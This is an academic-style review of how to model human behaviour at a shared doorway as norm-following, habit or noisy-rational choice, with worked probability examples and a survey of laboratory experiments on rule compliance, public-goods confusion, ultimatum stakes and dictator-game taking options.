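In *Norms and Bounded Rationality* (2001), Boyd and Richerson show that sensible norms can spread even when very few people understand why they are sensible, so custom might be a better guide than people's own judgment. Occasional learning, copying and a tendency to conform are enough. As a simplified example without conformity, suppose each newcomer to a group has a 5% chance of working out which of two rules is better, and otherwise copies someone at random. If nobody follows the better rule at the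 start, 90% will follow it after the group has been replaced 45 times, although only one person in twenty will have worked out that it is better. A tendency to copy the majority would slow the rule's spread at first and speed it up later. Copying also benefits each person by sparing them the effort of learning alone, as Henrich, Young and colleagues (1999) point out.

People who learned the load rule this way would be slow to drop it. If the payoffs changed so that the old rule became the worse one, the group in the example would need another 45 replacements for 90% to switch, whereas people who calculated would switch as soon as they noticed the change.

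### Rules as stored agreements

Contractualism is the view that when people's interests conflict, they should do what everyone affected would agree to under fair conditions. Few people have time to negotiate every conflict. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2026) propose in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* that AI systems should approximate such agreements with methods that take less time and effort, and they draw on research suggesting that people already do this.

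Having everyone meet and bargain takes the most effort. A person can instead imagine the bargaining, or ask what would happen if everybody behaved in a certain way. Applying a rule based on earlier agreements about similar cases takes the least effort, but it is also the least accurate method, because the current case may differ from the ones the rule was made for.

Levine and colleagues suggest choosing the method m with the highest value of

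expected mutual benefit of the result − cost of using m

They measure mutual benefit by multiplying what each person gains compared with having no agreement. Suppose two people meet at a doorway and one is carrying a load. If the carrier goes first, the carrier gains 6 and the other person 3, so the mutual benefit is 18. If the other person goes first, the gains are 2 and 5, and the mutual benefit is 10. Applying a rule takes 1 unit of effort, and imagining the negotiation takes 4 but always finds the better arrangement.

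When the rule is right 90% of the time, following it is worth 0.9 × 18 + 0.1 × 10 − 1, or 16.2, and imagining the negotiation is worth 14, so the person should follow the rule. In an unfamiliar situation where the rule is right only half the time, following it is worth 13, so the person should imagine the negotiation instead.

Levine and colleagues say there are other ways to formalise the idea. A drawback of this one is that the best method can depend on the units. For example, measuring everything in half-points would double the costs but quadruple a two-person benefit.

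Their theory credits people with more insight than Simon's does. Simon's docile person often can't tell a useful rule from one that disadvantages them, whereas a resource-rational person notices when a rule fits badly and puts in more effort. The theory also conflicts with Anderson's view that private preferences don't enter into a decision while a norm has authority, because it says people decide whether to use a norm partly by how much effort thinking would take. The paper's experiment steers a language model between methods that need less or more computation, so the evidence that people choose among methods this way has to come from earlier psychological research.

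### Rational learners with a shared convention

Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, make rationality and shared convention two separate requirements on a population. Its members play a game repeatedly in pairs, and each knows only their own payoffs. The population is "socially intelligent" if it meets both requirements, apart from small errors:

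- Each member is consistent, meaning that they earn about as much as they would have by repeating whichever single action was best against what their partner did.
- Any two members are compatible, meaning that together they do about as well as in some equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both of them.

Two people who learn from their results can still settle on a poor equilibrium, so consistency alone is not enough. A convention can supply the compatibility. In one construction, people who share the convention open with a handshake, a sequence of moves that reveals their payoffs, and then play the equilibrium that the convention assigns to those payoffs. In effect, they follow the norm conditionally and fall back on self-interest. If someone's losses pass a threshold, they abandon the convention and switch to a learning method that limits their losses against any partner.

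An outside agent doesn't know the population's handshake. Loftin and colleagues prove that knowing the population is socially intelligent isn't enough to guarantee cooperation with it, so the agent has to learn from recordings of members playing with one another. The number it needs depends heavily on whether the members are consistent.

If they are compatible but not consistent, one wrong move in the handshake may lead the partner to punish the agent for the rest of the game. The agent must therefore have seen most of the possible openings. With N actions and k steps, there are N²ᵏ openings. With two actions, that is 1,024 for five steps and more than a million for ten.

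If the members are also consistent, the agent can imitate them for a short opening and then commit to its own strategy. It chooses this strategy so that a partner who responds well to it will, on average, do at least about as well as in the opening. The agent no longer has to know how members behave throughout the game, because it can rely on them to adapt. The paper's upper limit on the partner's expected losses contains a term that grows with the number of steps the agent imitates and shrinks as it sees more recordings. With two actions, the main factor in that term is 256 for a three-step opening and over 4 trillion if the agent imitates all 20 steps of a game.

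For a robot in a building, this suggests watching people long enough to learn who usually goes first, then behaving predictably and letting them adjust. However, the result is proved for repeated games, and two strangers at a doorway may meet only once. Loftin and colleagues also conceded in 2023 that most real agents, including people, are unlikely to use learning methods that meet the strict form of consistency. They thought it more realistic that people form an idea of what their partner usually does and respond to that.

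### A formula with a default

The noisy-rational formula needs only one extra term to include habits and norms:

P(a) = p0(a) × exp(β × V(a)) / Σ p0(b) × exp(β × V(b))

Here p0(a) is the default probability that the person would take action a, out of habit or because a norm calls for it, before considering the payoffs on this occasion. If every action has the same default probability, p0 cancels out and leaves the noisy-rational model. If β is 0, the payoffs have no effect and the person acts purely from habit, much as in the pattern-completion theory. Designers have used the same formula in agents that play the board game Diplomacy.

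Suppose the person at the doorway has a load, and people with loads go first 90% of the time by default. As before, this person thinks the robot is equally likely to go or wait, so going is worth 0 and waiting 5. With β at 0.2, they go with probability

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × exp(1)) = 0.77

The payoffs make the person only somewhat less likely to follow the habit. If every payoff is five times as large, the values become 0 and 25, and the probability of going falls to 0.06. The robot should wait under the original payoffs and go under the larger ones. The switch comes when the payoffs are about 2.9 times their original size.

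The formula also has a justification in terms of limited thought. Cundy and Filan explain in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that Ortega and Braun derived it in 2013 from a person who starts with default probabilities and has to spend effort to change them. This person chooses the probabilities P that maximise

Σ P(a) × V(a) − (1/β) × Σ P(a) × ln(P(a) / p0(a))

The first sum is the expected value of the choice. The second is a penalty that grows as P moves away from the default, and it is larger when β is low. At the doorway, lowering the probability of not waiting from 0.9 to 0.77 raises the expected value from 0.5 to 1.16. That gain of 0.66 exceeds the penalty of 0.37. Always waiting would raise the expected value to 5, a gain of 4.5, but the penalty would be 11.5. When the payoffs are five times as large, the gain from always waiting is 22.5 and the penalty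 is still 11.5, so the person comes close to always waiting.

This treats a norm as a starting point that takes effort to leave. Krupka and Weber's model treats it as something the person cares about and adds it to the action's value. For any fixed β, the two are mathematically the same. With β at 0.2, a default of 0.9 for going and 0.1 for not going has the same effect as an 11-point bonus for going, so no choice made at that β could show whether the person has the habit or the preference.

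The models make different predictions when β changes. Suppose giving people more time to think raises β to 0.5. If the norm is a default, they go less often, with probability 0.42, because more thinking lets them move away from it. If it is a preference worth 11 points, they go more often, with probability 0.95, because they make fewer errors in pursuing what they want. So time pressure should increase compliance with a norm that acts as a default and reduce compliance with one that people value.

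### Habit on some occasions or on all of them

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, combine habit and calculation differently. Their paper is about AI systems that aim to preserve people's power to achieve their goals, and such a system needs a model of what people will do. They suggest that a person sometimes acts from a habitual default that reflects social norms, and otherwise makes a noisy-rational choice. An earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), contains nearly the same proposal. If ν is the probability of acting from habit, then

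P(a) = ν × p0(a) + (1 − ν) × P_noisy(a)

where P_noisy is the ordinary noisy-rational probability. Norms enter this model in a second place too, because they shape what the person expects other people to do, and so the values of the actions.

With ν at 0.79, the mixture gives the same prediction as the default formula at the original stakes, but the two differ sharply when the payoffs rise:

| Model, with β = 0.2 | Person goes, original payoffs | Person goes, payoffs five times as large | Robot's best response |
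|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy-rational | 0.27 | 0.01 | Go both times |
| Default formula | 0.77 | 0.06 | Wait, then go |
| Mixture, 79% habit | 0.77 | 0.71 | Wait both times |
| Pure habit | 0.90 | 0.90 | Wait both times |

In the mixture, higher stakes can't affect the share of choices a person makes from habit, because a person acting from habit doesn't look at the payoffs. The two models would agree again if high stakes made people less likely to act from habit, as Levine and colleagues would expect. A designer would then have to estimate how ν depends on the stakes, which adds another adjustable part to the model.

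Heitzig and Potham offer the model as an example and haven't tested it on people. They chose it partly to give the AI system the right incentives, such as a reason to steer people towards situations where they make fewer mistakes. A model can serve that purpose well without being the best predictor of behaviour.

### Many explanations for the same behaviour

The habit worth 11 points is a small example of a general identifiability problem. A model is identifiable if the available data could distinguish it from rival models. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't identify what a person wants.

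One model splits a person into a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. An observer who sees only the behaviour has to infer both. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

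Take someone who always goes first when carrying a load. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof applies to this person in at least three ways:

| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| To do exactly what they do | Always takes the best action |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed pattern of behaviour, whatever the rewards |
| To avoid doing what they do | Always takes the worst action |

All three fit every observation. The person who wants nothing is an extreme rule-follower, and the one who takes the best action is an extreme optimiser.

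Choosing the simplest explanation would not reliably pick out a believable one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Each explanation in the table needs little more than a description of the behaviour, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be. They argue, but do not prove, that a believable account would be longer because it would also have to specify which choices were mistakes and how serious they were. They do prove that any believable account has a rival of about the same length in which the person wants the opposite and plans as if trying to avoid getting it.

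A robot needs to choose between these explanations if it has to help people, but not if it only has to predict them in situations it has already seen. Suppose the person goes first out of duty but would rather put the load down and rest. A robot that inferred that they love going first might keep holding doors open for them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, whatever the robot does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes the robot's loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

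Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to start with some assumptions about what people want or how they reason, and can't derive these from behaviour. People seem to share such assumptions, since they often agree about who is acting irrationally, but the agreement is limited. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and other research in which people's reports of their own values changed with the order of the questions.

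Designers can accept this result and still test particular models. The proof allows any planner, including one that always picks the worst action. A noisy-rational model with a fixed β and fixed beliefs is far more restricted, so an experiment can prove it wrong.

### When an optimiser and a rule-follower act alike

Even restricted models can make such similar predictions that it takes many observations to tell them apart. Suppose the local convention is that people carrying loads go first, so a noisy-rational person with a load expects the robot to wait. With β at 0.2, they go with probability 0.88, like the person who remembered seeing the robot stop. A rule-follower who complies 90% of the time goes with probability 0.90. An observer would need about 1,600 encounters, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right model. This estimate assumes the observer knows β exactly.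 If β could also be 0.22, the noisy-rational person might go with probability 0.90 too, and these choices could not separate the two models.

Watching one person repeatedly doesn't necessarily show whether they are following a rule or making errors. If someone who seems to gain by waiting goes ten times in a row, the run has a probability of 0.35 under the rule. Under the basic noisy-rational model, with a 0.27 chance of going each time, the probability is about two in a million, so the run is strong evidence for the rule over that model. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) proposes a model in which the randomness lies in which policy a person adopts, so the same person makes the same errors repeatedly. In a crude version, 27% of people always go and the rest always wait. The run then has a probability of 0.27, which leaves almost no evidence for the rule.

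An experimenter can learn much more by changing what the person expects. Suppose the person is credibly told that the robot will go. Going is now worth −10 and waiting is worth 10, so a noisy-rational person waits with probability 0.98. An unconditional rule-follower still goes 90% of the time and usually collides with the robot. If one person goes after hearing this, the odds of the unconditional rule over noisy rationality rise by a factor of 50.

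Most norm theorists, however, don't think people are so rigid. A conditional norm-follower of the kind Bicchieri describes may stop complying when they learn that the robot won't comply. If they then wait, they act just as the noisy-rational person would. This test can therefore rule out rigid rule-following, which few people defend, but it can't distinguish the more plausible, conditional kind from bounded rationality.

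### Five changes that could separate the models

Experimenters have tried versions of all five changes below. The predictions are for a person carrying a load and assume that nothing else about the person changes. In the first row, the person thinks the robot is equally likely to go or wait.

| Change | Noisy-rational | Unconditional rule-follower | Conditional norm-follower | Default formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
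| Higher stakes (payoffs × 5) | Goes less often (0.27 to 0.01) | No change (0.90) | No change | Goes much less often (0.77 to 0.06) |
| More experience of the results | Moves towards the best response to what partners do | No change | Complies more if partners comply, less if they don't | Moves towards the best response, unless repetition strengthens the habit |
| New label, same payoffs | No change | Changes if the label suggests a different rule | Changes if the label suggests a different rule | Changes if the label suggests a different default |
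| Changed expectations (the robot will go) | Waits (0.98) | Still goes (0.90) | May stop complying | Usually waits (0.86) |
| Computer partner that acts as a person would | No change | No change if the rule covers computers | May stop complying if they think a computer has no view of what they should do | Changes if the default is weaker with computers |

A supporter of bounded rationality can explain even the effect of the new label, which looks like the cleanest test because an optimiser has no reason to care what a game is called. They can say that the name changed what people expected their partner to do. A noisy-rational person goes with probability 0.27 if they think the robot is equally likely to go or wait, and 0.88 if they are sure it will wait. A label that changed this belief could therefore have a large effect without any norm. The same explanation works for the effect of a computer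 partner, if people expect computers to play differently.

Beliefs about the other party can even reverse the predicted effect of higher stakes. Someone who reasons two steps ahead expects the other party to be cautious, and much more so when the payoffs are five times as large, so their own probability of going rises from 0.60 to almost 1. If people went more often at high stakes, an experimenter could attribute it to either loyalty to the load rule or a second step of reasoning.

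Experience is the weakest of the five tests, because both sides can explain almost any result by what people learned. If compliance falls over many rounds, people may have discovered that breaking the rule benefits them, or they may have seen others break it and stopped feeling bound by it. The prediction about changed expectations is the hardest to defend this way, because the experimenter sets those expectations directly. If it failed, its defenders could only say that people didn't believe what they were told.

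Experimenters can rule out many of these replies by measuring beliefs as well as choices. They can ask people what they expect their partner to do and pay them for accurate answers. In the computer condition, they can have the computer repeat choices that earlier human partners made, and tell people so. If people who report the same expectations still behave differently, beliefs about the partner's action can't explain the difference. A supporter of bounded rationality would then have to change the payoffs or β, perhaps by saying that people dislike losing to a machine. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that they can do this, but it commits them to a claim they can test elsewhere.

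A conditional norm-follower also has beliefs about what others think people should do, and an experimenter can change those beliefs while keeping the partner's behaviour fixed. Suppose the robot is carrying a load, the person's hands are empty, and the person knows that this robot always stops for people. The experimenter tells everyone that most people let a loaded robot go first. Half are then told that most people think one should do this, and the other half that most people think it doesn't matter. A noisy-rational person goes with probability 0.88 in both groups, because the robot will stop either way. A conditional norm-follower waits more often in the first group. Fear of disapproval could produce the same difference, but much less easily if nobody is watching.

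## Mistake or rule: laboratory experiments that bear on the difference

Economists have tried several of these changes in simple games for real money, usually between anonymous strangers. In the dictator game, which Krupka and Weber used, one person alone decides how to divide money with another. In an ultimatum game, the second person can reject the offer, in which case neither gets anything. In a public-goods game, each member of a group divides some money between a private account and a shared project that pays everyone equally, including members who put nothing in.

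A self-interested and perfectly rational person would keep the whole sum as dictator, accept any ultimatum offer above zero and contribute nothing to the public good. Real players do none of these things reliably. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports that dictators on average forgo 28% of what they could have gained. People reject ultimatum offers of less than a fifth of the sum about half the time, according to Colin Camerer's 2003 survey *Behavioral Game Theory*. Contributions to public goods start high and usually decline as the game repeats. In experiments James Andreoni published in 1995, they fell by about half over ten rounds.

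If these are mistakes, they should become rarer as people come to understand the game. Understanding the game should make less difference if people are following rules, such as sharing a windfall or matching what others give. A third explanation is what economists call a social preference, which means the person cares how much other people get. Such a person may be perfectly rational and follow no rule.

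### A red light that nobody enforces

Gächter and colleagues took other people out of the task, so a social preference couldn't explain why someone followed the rule. Each participant moved a circle across a screen to a red traffic light and then on to a finishing line. They started with 20 units of money, worth a dollar, and lost one unit every second. The light turned green after 12 seconds. Participants read that they would earn most by finishing as fast as possible and could move on whenever they liked, but also that the rule was to wait for green. People who waited typically earned 35 cents, compared with 85 for those who didn't. Breaking the rule harmed nobody and carried no penalty, and participants were anonymous.

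The researchers ran four sets of experiments with 14,034 participants, most of them American online workers. In the baseline versions, between 55% and 70% of people waited. The result doesn't depend on the picture of a traffic light, since 59.7% waited in an abstract version where the rule was to stay in a grey area until a cross disappeared. In a laboratory in Nottingham, 60.2% of 103 students waited.

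Noise can't produce these figures alone, because no more than half of people would wait if they cared only about the money.

Some participants may not have noticed how much money they lost by waiting. To check this, the researchers had some of them answer two questions about the earnings from waiting and from moving early. Of the participants who were not asked these questions, 70.0% waited, compared with 57.8% of those who were. Inattention might therefore account for about 12 percentage points of the waiting. That may be an overestimate, because the questions also drew attention to the money and may have prompted people to reconsider a rule they would otherwise have followed automatically.

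Practice didn't reduce waiting either. One group answered the questions and then did the task three times alone. The share who waited was 49.8% on the first attempt, 63.2% on the second and 59.0% on the third. They had watched their money count down, so waiting should have become rarer if it came from a misunderstanding.

### Incentives and expectations

The last set of experiments added reasons to wait, one at a time. In the second version, breaking the rule cancelled a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross. The third and fourth kept the donation and added a chance that the computer would inspect the decision and take all the earnings of anyone who had broken the rule. The average earnings below are calculated from the typical earnings of 85 and 35 cents.

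| Consequence of breaking the rule | Average earned by breaking it | Average earned by waiting | Share who waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 cents | 35 cents | 55% |
| The charity loses $1 | 85 cents | 35 cents | 61% |
| Also a 10% chance of losing all earnings | 76.5 cents | 35 cents | 62% |
| Also a 90% chance of losing all earnings | 8.5 cents | 35 cents | 78% |

People who cared only about average earnings would never wait in the first three versions and always wait in the fourth. The donation added about 7 points to compliance, the small risk of punishment almost nothing, and the large risk 16. Incentives matter, but most of the compliance was there before the researchers added any.

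The fourth version also gives a rough idea of how much error to expect, since 22% broke the rule when doing so would probably lose them money. If noise explained all of this rule-breaking, the same β would predict that about 8% of people wait in the first version, but 55% did.

Gächter and colleagues also measured expectations. Using Krupka and Weber's matching method, they asked one group how socially appropriate most people would consider waiting and moving early. Nearly 80% rated waiting as very appropriate, and 90% rated moving early as somewhat or very inappropriate. The researchers paid another group for accurate guesses about how many people had waited, and the median guess was 60%. So even with this pointless rule, people held both of the expectations in Bicchieri's definition of a social norm.

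To find out whether behaviour depended on these expectations, the researchers asked people what they would do in five scenarios, in which anything from almost nobody to almost everybody else waited. Average compliance rose from 28.5% in the lowest scenario to 56% in the highest. Behind that average were several kinds of people:

| Response to the five scenarios | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Always waited | 20% |
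| Waited only if enough others did | 31% |
| Never waited | 34% |
| No consistent direction | 15% |

A separate group gave similar answers to the same questions about how many others disapproved of moving early. Combining the experiments, the researchers estimate that about 23% of participants were unconditional rule-followers, which they treat as a lower bound on what respect for the rule itself could explain. Roughly another 30% were conditional followers.

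These were answers about imagined scenarios, so the researchers also showed people recordings of earlier participants. Seeing a single rule-breaker in a group of two or more lowered compliance by about 8 points, while seeing everyone comply hardly raised it. When all six others went through the red light, 55% of people still waited, compared with 77% of those who saw nobody. Seeing others break the rule made people less likely to follow it, as one would expect among conditional norm-followers, but most still complied.

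### An experimenter's rule and an ordinary one

In these experiments, the person who stated the rule also paid the participants. People may have waited because they took the rule as a request from the researchers, in which case the study measures politeness toward the researchers. Gächter and colleagues accept that following the rule is a kind of obedience to the experimenter. They argue that this is what they set out to study, because a rule is by nature a demand.

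That is a good answer for rules that somebody has issued, such as traffic laws or a sign in a corridor. It is less convincing for the doorway, where nobody announces that people with loads go first. A person there has to recognise the situation, recall a rule and decide whether it applies. The traffic-light task required none of these steps. The researchers mention rules that emerge without an authority as a subject for later work.

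Some evidence suggests that the task measures more than deference. People who followed the rule were more prone to shame, and other research has found them more likely to match other people's contributions in a cooperation game. In a similar task, which asked people to put balls into the less profitable of two buckets, individuals behaved much the same way when they repeated it a month later. These are correlations, but they suggest a trait that people bring to the laboratory.

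The compliance rates may be less stable. The supplement to *Why people follow rules* reports that only 25% of 381 online workers complied in a further run in 2021. The researchers discount this run because 60% of the participants had suspicious internet addresses and 40% said they had done a similar task before. These are serious faults, but compliance was only 32% even among people new to the task. Only 40 people who did the traffic-light version were both new to the task and had no suspicious address. The paper is strong evidence that many people will follow a clearly stated rule at a small cost to themselves when nobody is watching, but it gives less reason to trust any particular percentage or to assume that people treat unstated rules the same way.

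### Contributing to a computer

In public-goods games, the case that players are making mistakes is much stronger. *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (Houser and Kurzban, 2002) used groups of four in which each player had 50 tokens per round. A token was worth one cent in the player's private account. In the shared project it paid half a cent to each of the four players, so contributing it gave the group a net gain of one cent but left the contributor half a cent worse off. If everyone contributed everything, each earned $1. A player who kept all 50 tokens while the others contributed theirs earned $1.25.

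Houser and Kurzban had 20 people play in human groups and 32 play with three computers each. They told the people playing with computers that the computers' contributions were fixed in advance, and showed them the total of those contributions before they chose their own. No other player could benefit from what these people contributed, so Houser and Kurzban attributed all of their contributions to confusion.

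| | Human groups | Groups with computers |
|---|---|---|
| Average over ten rounds | 52.8% | 28.6% |
| First round | 62% | 46% |
| Last round | 51% | 14% |

People contributed 54% as much when playing with computers as when playing with people, so the researchers concluded that confusion accounts for about half of all cooperation in the ordinary game. They also concluded that people's growing understanding of the game could explain the whole decline in contributions.

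Subtracting the computer figures isolates social motives only if people are equally confused in both conditions. The remainder grew from 16 points in the first round to 37 in the last, and it would be odd for people to become that much more generous while contributions around them were falling. More likely, people learned faster with computers, where, as Houser and Kurzban point out, the incentives may have been easier to see. In that case, some of the late contributions in human groups were still mistakes. The human figures also come from only five groups.

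Later studies examined conditional cooperators, people who contribute more when the rest of the group does. The usual test is the strategy method, in which players state in advance how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others. Economists had taken the results as evidence that many people give up money to be fair. In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) gave the test to people playing with computers and found the same types of player. About 50% were conditional cooperators, and *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* reports the same share for an earlier study with computers. People who misunderstood how to maximise their income cooperated more. In the university's announcement of the study, *New experiments challenge economic game assumptions* (2016), Burton-Chellew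 said that many players seemed to think generosity would make them money.

*The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) repeated this with 845 people, each of whom completed the test once with human partners and once with computers that contributed at random. On average, they gave 34% of their money when playing with people and 30% with computers. 83% gave something to computers, even though doing so earned them nothing. Only 7% matched other people's contributions and gave computers nothing, as a fair-minded person who understood the game would.

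The form people filled in also affected their answers. When the boxes already contained zeros, 30% of people gave nothing to computers in any scenario, compared with one person in 64 when the boxes contained the maximum contribution. Changing the numbers cost no money, so people seem to have taken the form as a hint about what to do.

### The reply, and the replies to it

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, argued that the earlier players had received too little instruction. Their participants answered ten questions with feedback and couldn't start until they got the answers right. By the researchers' measure, only 2.5% in one study and 4% in the other then misunderstood the game. People contributed significantly more when playing with humans than with computers, and the mix of player types also differed significantly.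 Wang and colleagues concluded that social preferences are crucial to cooperation with people, and suggested that social norms may be the main reason people contribute when playing with computers.

The figures of 2.5% and 4% depend on the question asked. Wang and colleagues asked how much a player should contribute to maximise their own earnings if the rest of the group had contributed 30 (the correct answer is nothing). Burton-Chellew and his co-authors had asked whether the best amount depends on what the others contribute (the correct answer is no). Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that 74% of participants in the second study got this question wrong after passing the quiz. Some may have thought that their own choice could influence the others within the same round. The reply treats the question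 as not directly relevant, but it matters because someone who believed they could influence the others would have a selfish reason to contribute.

With only 72 participants, the second study could easily have missed a link between this mistake and how people played. Strømland and colleagues cite a much larger study of 2,042 people, in which about 40% got a question like Wang's wrong despite an earlier quiz, and misunderstanding did affect the mix of player types. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that the experiment had no comparison group with ordinary instructions, so it can't show that the extra questions reduced confusion. Replying to Strømland and colleagues, Wang and colleagues maintain that researchers should minimise confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation. That is sensible advice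 for designing an experiment, but it doesn't settle how much of the cooperation in earlier experiments came from confusion.

Wang's result does show that people distinguish humans from computers when they have had thorough instruction. It doesn't show that confusion is rare.

### Habits that carry over to computers

People who contribute when playing with a computer may be following a norm they learned from a lifetime of sharing with other people, although both sides have at times assumed that such contributions come from a mistake about the payoffs. They could know exactly what the contribution costs and still match what the group gives out of habit. In the formula with a default, p0 would then be the same in both conditions, and subtracting contributions in the computer condition from those in the human condition would remove the norm along with the error.

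Houser and Kurzban recognised part of this problem, noting that participants might have contributed to avoid looking greedy, since the experimenters knew who was playing with computers. The 2022 study discusses habit and mentions earlier research in which people who said they treated computers like humans also gave them more. Those people could have been following a habit learned with people, but they could also have been confused and thought the best contribution depended on the other players, whoever they were.

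One remedy is to use a partner that nobody would treat as a person. *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma* used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. People cooperated with a computer about as often as with a human, but they defected 16% more often with a roulette wheel. The researchers told them nothing about how the computer worked. This suggests that a computer is a poor control, because people may respond to it socially.

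However, the computers in the 2022 study were much like roulette wheels because they chose at random. Participants knew this and still gave the computers 89% as much as they gave people. The prisoner's dilemma has only two options and is easier to understand, so confusion about the public-goods game remains a good explanation for much of the giving to computers.

A second remedy is to change the payoffs and see whether people respond as if they understood them. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, used the strategy method to identify a quarter of their participants as strong conditional cooperators, then examined how this group's contributions changed with the financial incentives. The pattern fits compliance with a norm better than confusion. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* reports that people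 contributed no more when each contribution returned more money. This counts against simple noise, since a mistake that costs less should be more common. The result is consistent with a rule such as "put in about half", but also with ignoring the payoffs altogether.

Practice can also help distinguish a mistake from a rule, because confusion should clear up as people see their results. Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, compared explanations for the decline in 237 games and found that learning from one's own earnings explained it best. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* tested this by controlling what people saw. Contributions fell most when players could see their own earnings, whether or not they could also see what the others gave. If the decline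 came from conditional cooperators losing patience with free-riders, information about the others should have mattered more. But *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) compared ordinary play with play under limited information and found that simple learning couldn't reproduce the whole pattern.

Contributions to computers fell from 46% to 14% over ten rounds, while compliance with the traffic-light rule rose over three attempts. The tasks differ in many ways, and compliance might also have fallen over ten rounds. But unlike waiting at the light, most early contributions to computers look like something people stop doing once they see what it costs.

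### Ultimatum games for large sums

Rejecting an offer is hard to explain as confusion, because the choice is between some money and none. A noisy-rational model can still account for rejections at a single level of stakes. If people reject 40% of offers of $2 out of $10, β is about 0.2 per dollar, and the model predicts that they will reject less than 2% of offers of $20 out of $100. Yet earlier researchers who raised the stakes substantially found that rejections stayed common, a result that Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues called puzzling in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011).

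"Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games" suggests that earlier experiments used too little money and produced too few low offers to show an effect of stakes. Its experiment, run in villages in north-east India, used sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees and instructions designed to encourage low offers. People were less likely to reject an offer of the same percentage when the sum was larger, and at the highest stakes they rejected almost no offers.

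That is strong evidence against an unconditional rule of refusing unfair offers. It fits a person who weighs the norm against money, as in Krupka and Weber's model, but only if the norm's weight also grows with the sum. A fixed penalty for accepting an insulting offer would, like noise, have little visible effect on choices after a tenfold increase in the stakes. People seem to mind being offered a fifth of $100 more than a fifth of $10, though not ten times more. Anderson's view that private gain doesn't count while a norm has authority is hard to reconcile with the villagers' choices, unless a large enough sum makes people think a different norm applies.

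### Adding an option to take

The economist John List changed the options in a dictator game instead of the stakes (*On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, 2007). Both players started with $5, and the dictator had another $5 to share. About 70% of dictators gave something. List then let other dictators give as before or take $1 from the other player. Only 35% gave anything, and about 20% took the dollar. When dictators could take up to $5, 10% gave.

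Adding an option to take money shouldn't affect someone who cares only about the final amounts and doesn't want to take. A person who preferred giving $1 to keeping everything can still give $1. Random error doesn't explain the drop in giving either, because in the noisy-rational formula a new option draws from all the old ones in proportion to how often people chose them. If 20% of people choose to take, the share who give should fall by a fifth, from 70% to 56%, but it fell by half, to 35%.

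A shared rule explains this more easily. Giving nothing is the meanest thing a dictator can do in the ordinary game, but it looks fairly decent when the dictator could also take the other player's money. When List had both players earn their money first, about two-thirds of dictators neither gave nor took, as if the rule were now to respect what each had worked for.

Nicholas Bardsley found a similar reversal in *Dictator Game Giving: Altruism or Artefact?* (2008) but drew a more sceptical conclusion. His explanation was that when participants can only give, they infer that the experiment is about giving, so they give. Adding a taking option removes that hint. Bardsley thought his data favoured this explanation over the idea that people's values depend on the options available.

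On both readings, people ask what someone in their position is supposed to do, as March and Olsen describe, and they need not have made a mistake about money. The readings differ on how people would behave outside the laboratory. If people were responding to the experimenter's hint, a robot's designer can learn very little from their giving about encounters where nobody has set up the options to make a point.

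### Less time to think

If cooperation is a default that takes effort to override, people in a hurry should cooperate more. Rand, Greene and Nowak reported this effect in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed* (2012). They asked some players in a public-goods game to decide within 10 seconds and others to wait at least that long. In the study that researchers later repeated, among players who kept to the time limits, those who had to decide quickly gave about 15 percentage points more than those who had to wait.

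In *Registered Replication Report: Rand, Greene, and Nowak (2012)*, published in 2017, Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues combined results from 21 laboratories that had repeated that study following a preregistered plan. Among people who obeyed the time limits, those who decided quickly gave 10.4 points more than those who waited. When the analysis included everyone in their randomly assigned groups, the difference was −0.4 points, compared with 8.6 in the original data.

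The first comparison is misleading because it excludes the 65.9% of people under time pressure who took too long, but only the 7.5% of the delayed group who answered too early. The people left in the time-pressure group are unusual, perhaps because they found the decision easy and meant to give anyway, so the two groups are no longer alike.

But when two-thirds of people miss a time limit, counting everyone dilutes any real effect. If pressure had raised contributions by 10 points among the third who met the deadline and done nothing to the rest, the full comparison should still have shown a rise of about 3.5 points, but it showed no effect. *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?*, an earlier set of experiments that also varied whether the other players were people or computers, found no effect of time pressure either. There is therefore no good evidence that hurrying people makes them cooperate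 more, as it should if cooperation is a default, or less, as it should if cooperation is a norm they value. An experiment in which most people miss the time limit also can't rule out a small effect in either direction.

### Sorting the departures

Contributions in the early rounds of public goods games are the clearest case of error. Many people contribute even when the other players are computers, people who misunderstand the game tend to contribute more, and contributions fall when players see their own earnings. A partner model that treated a newcomer's generosity in such a game as a fixed rule would soon make wrong predictions.

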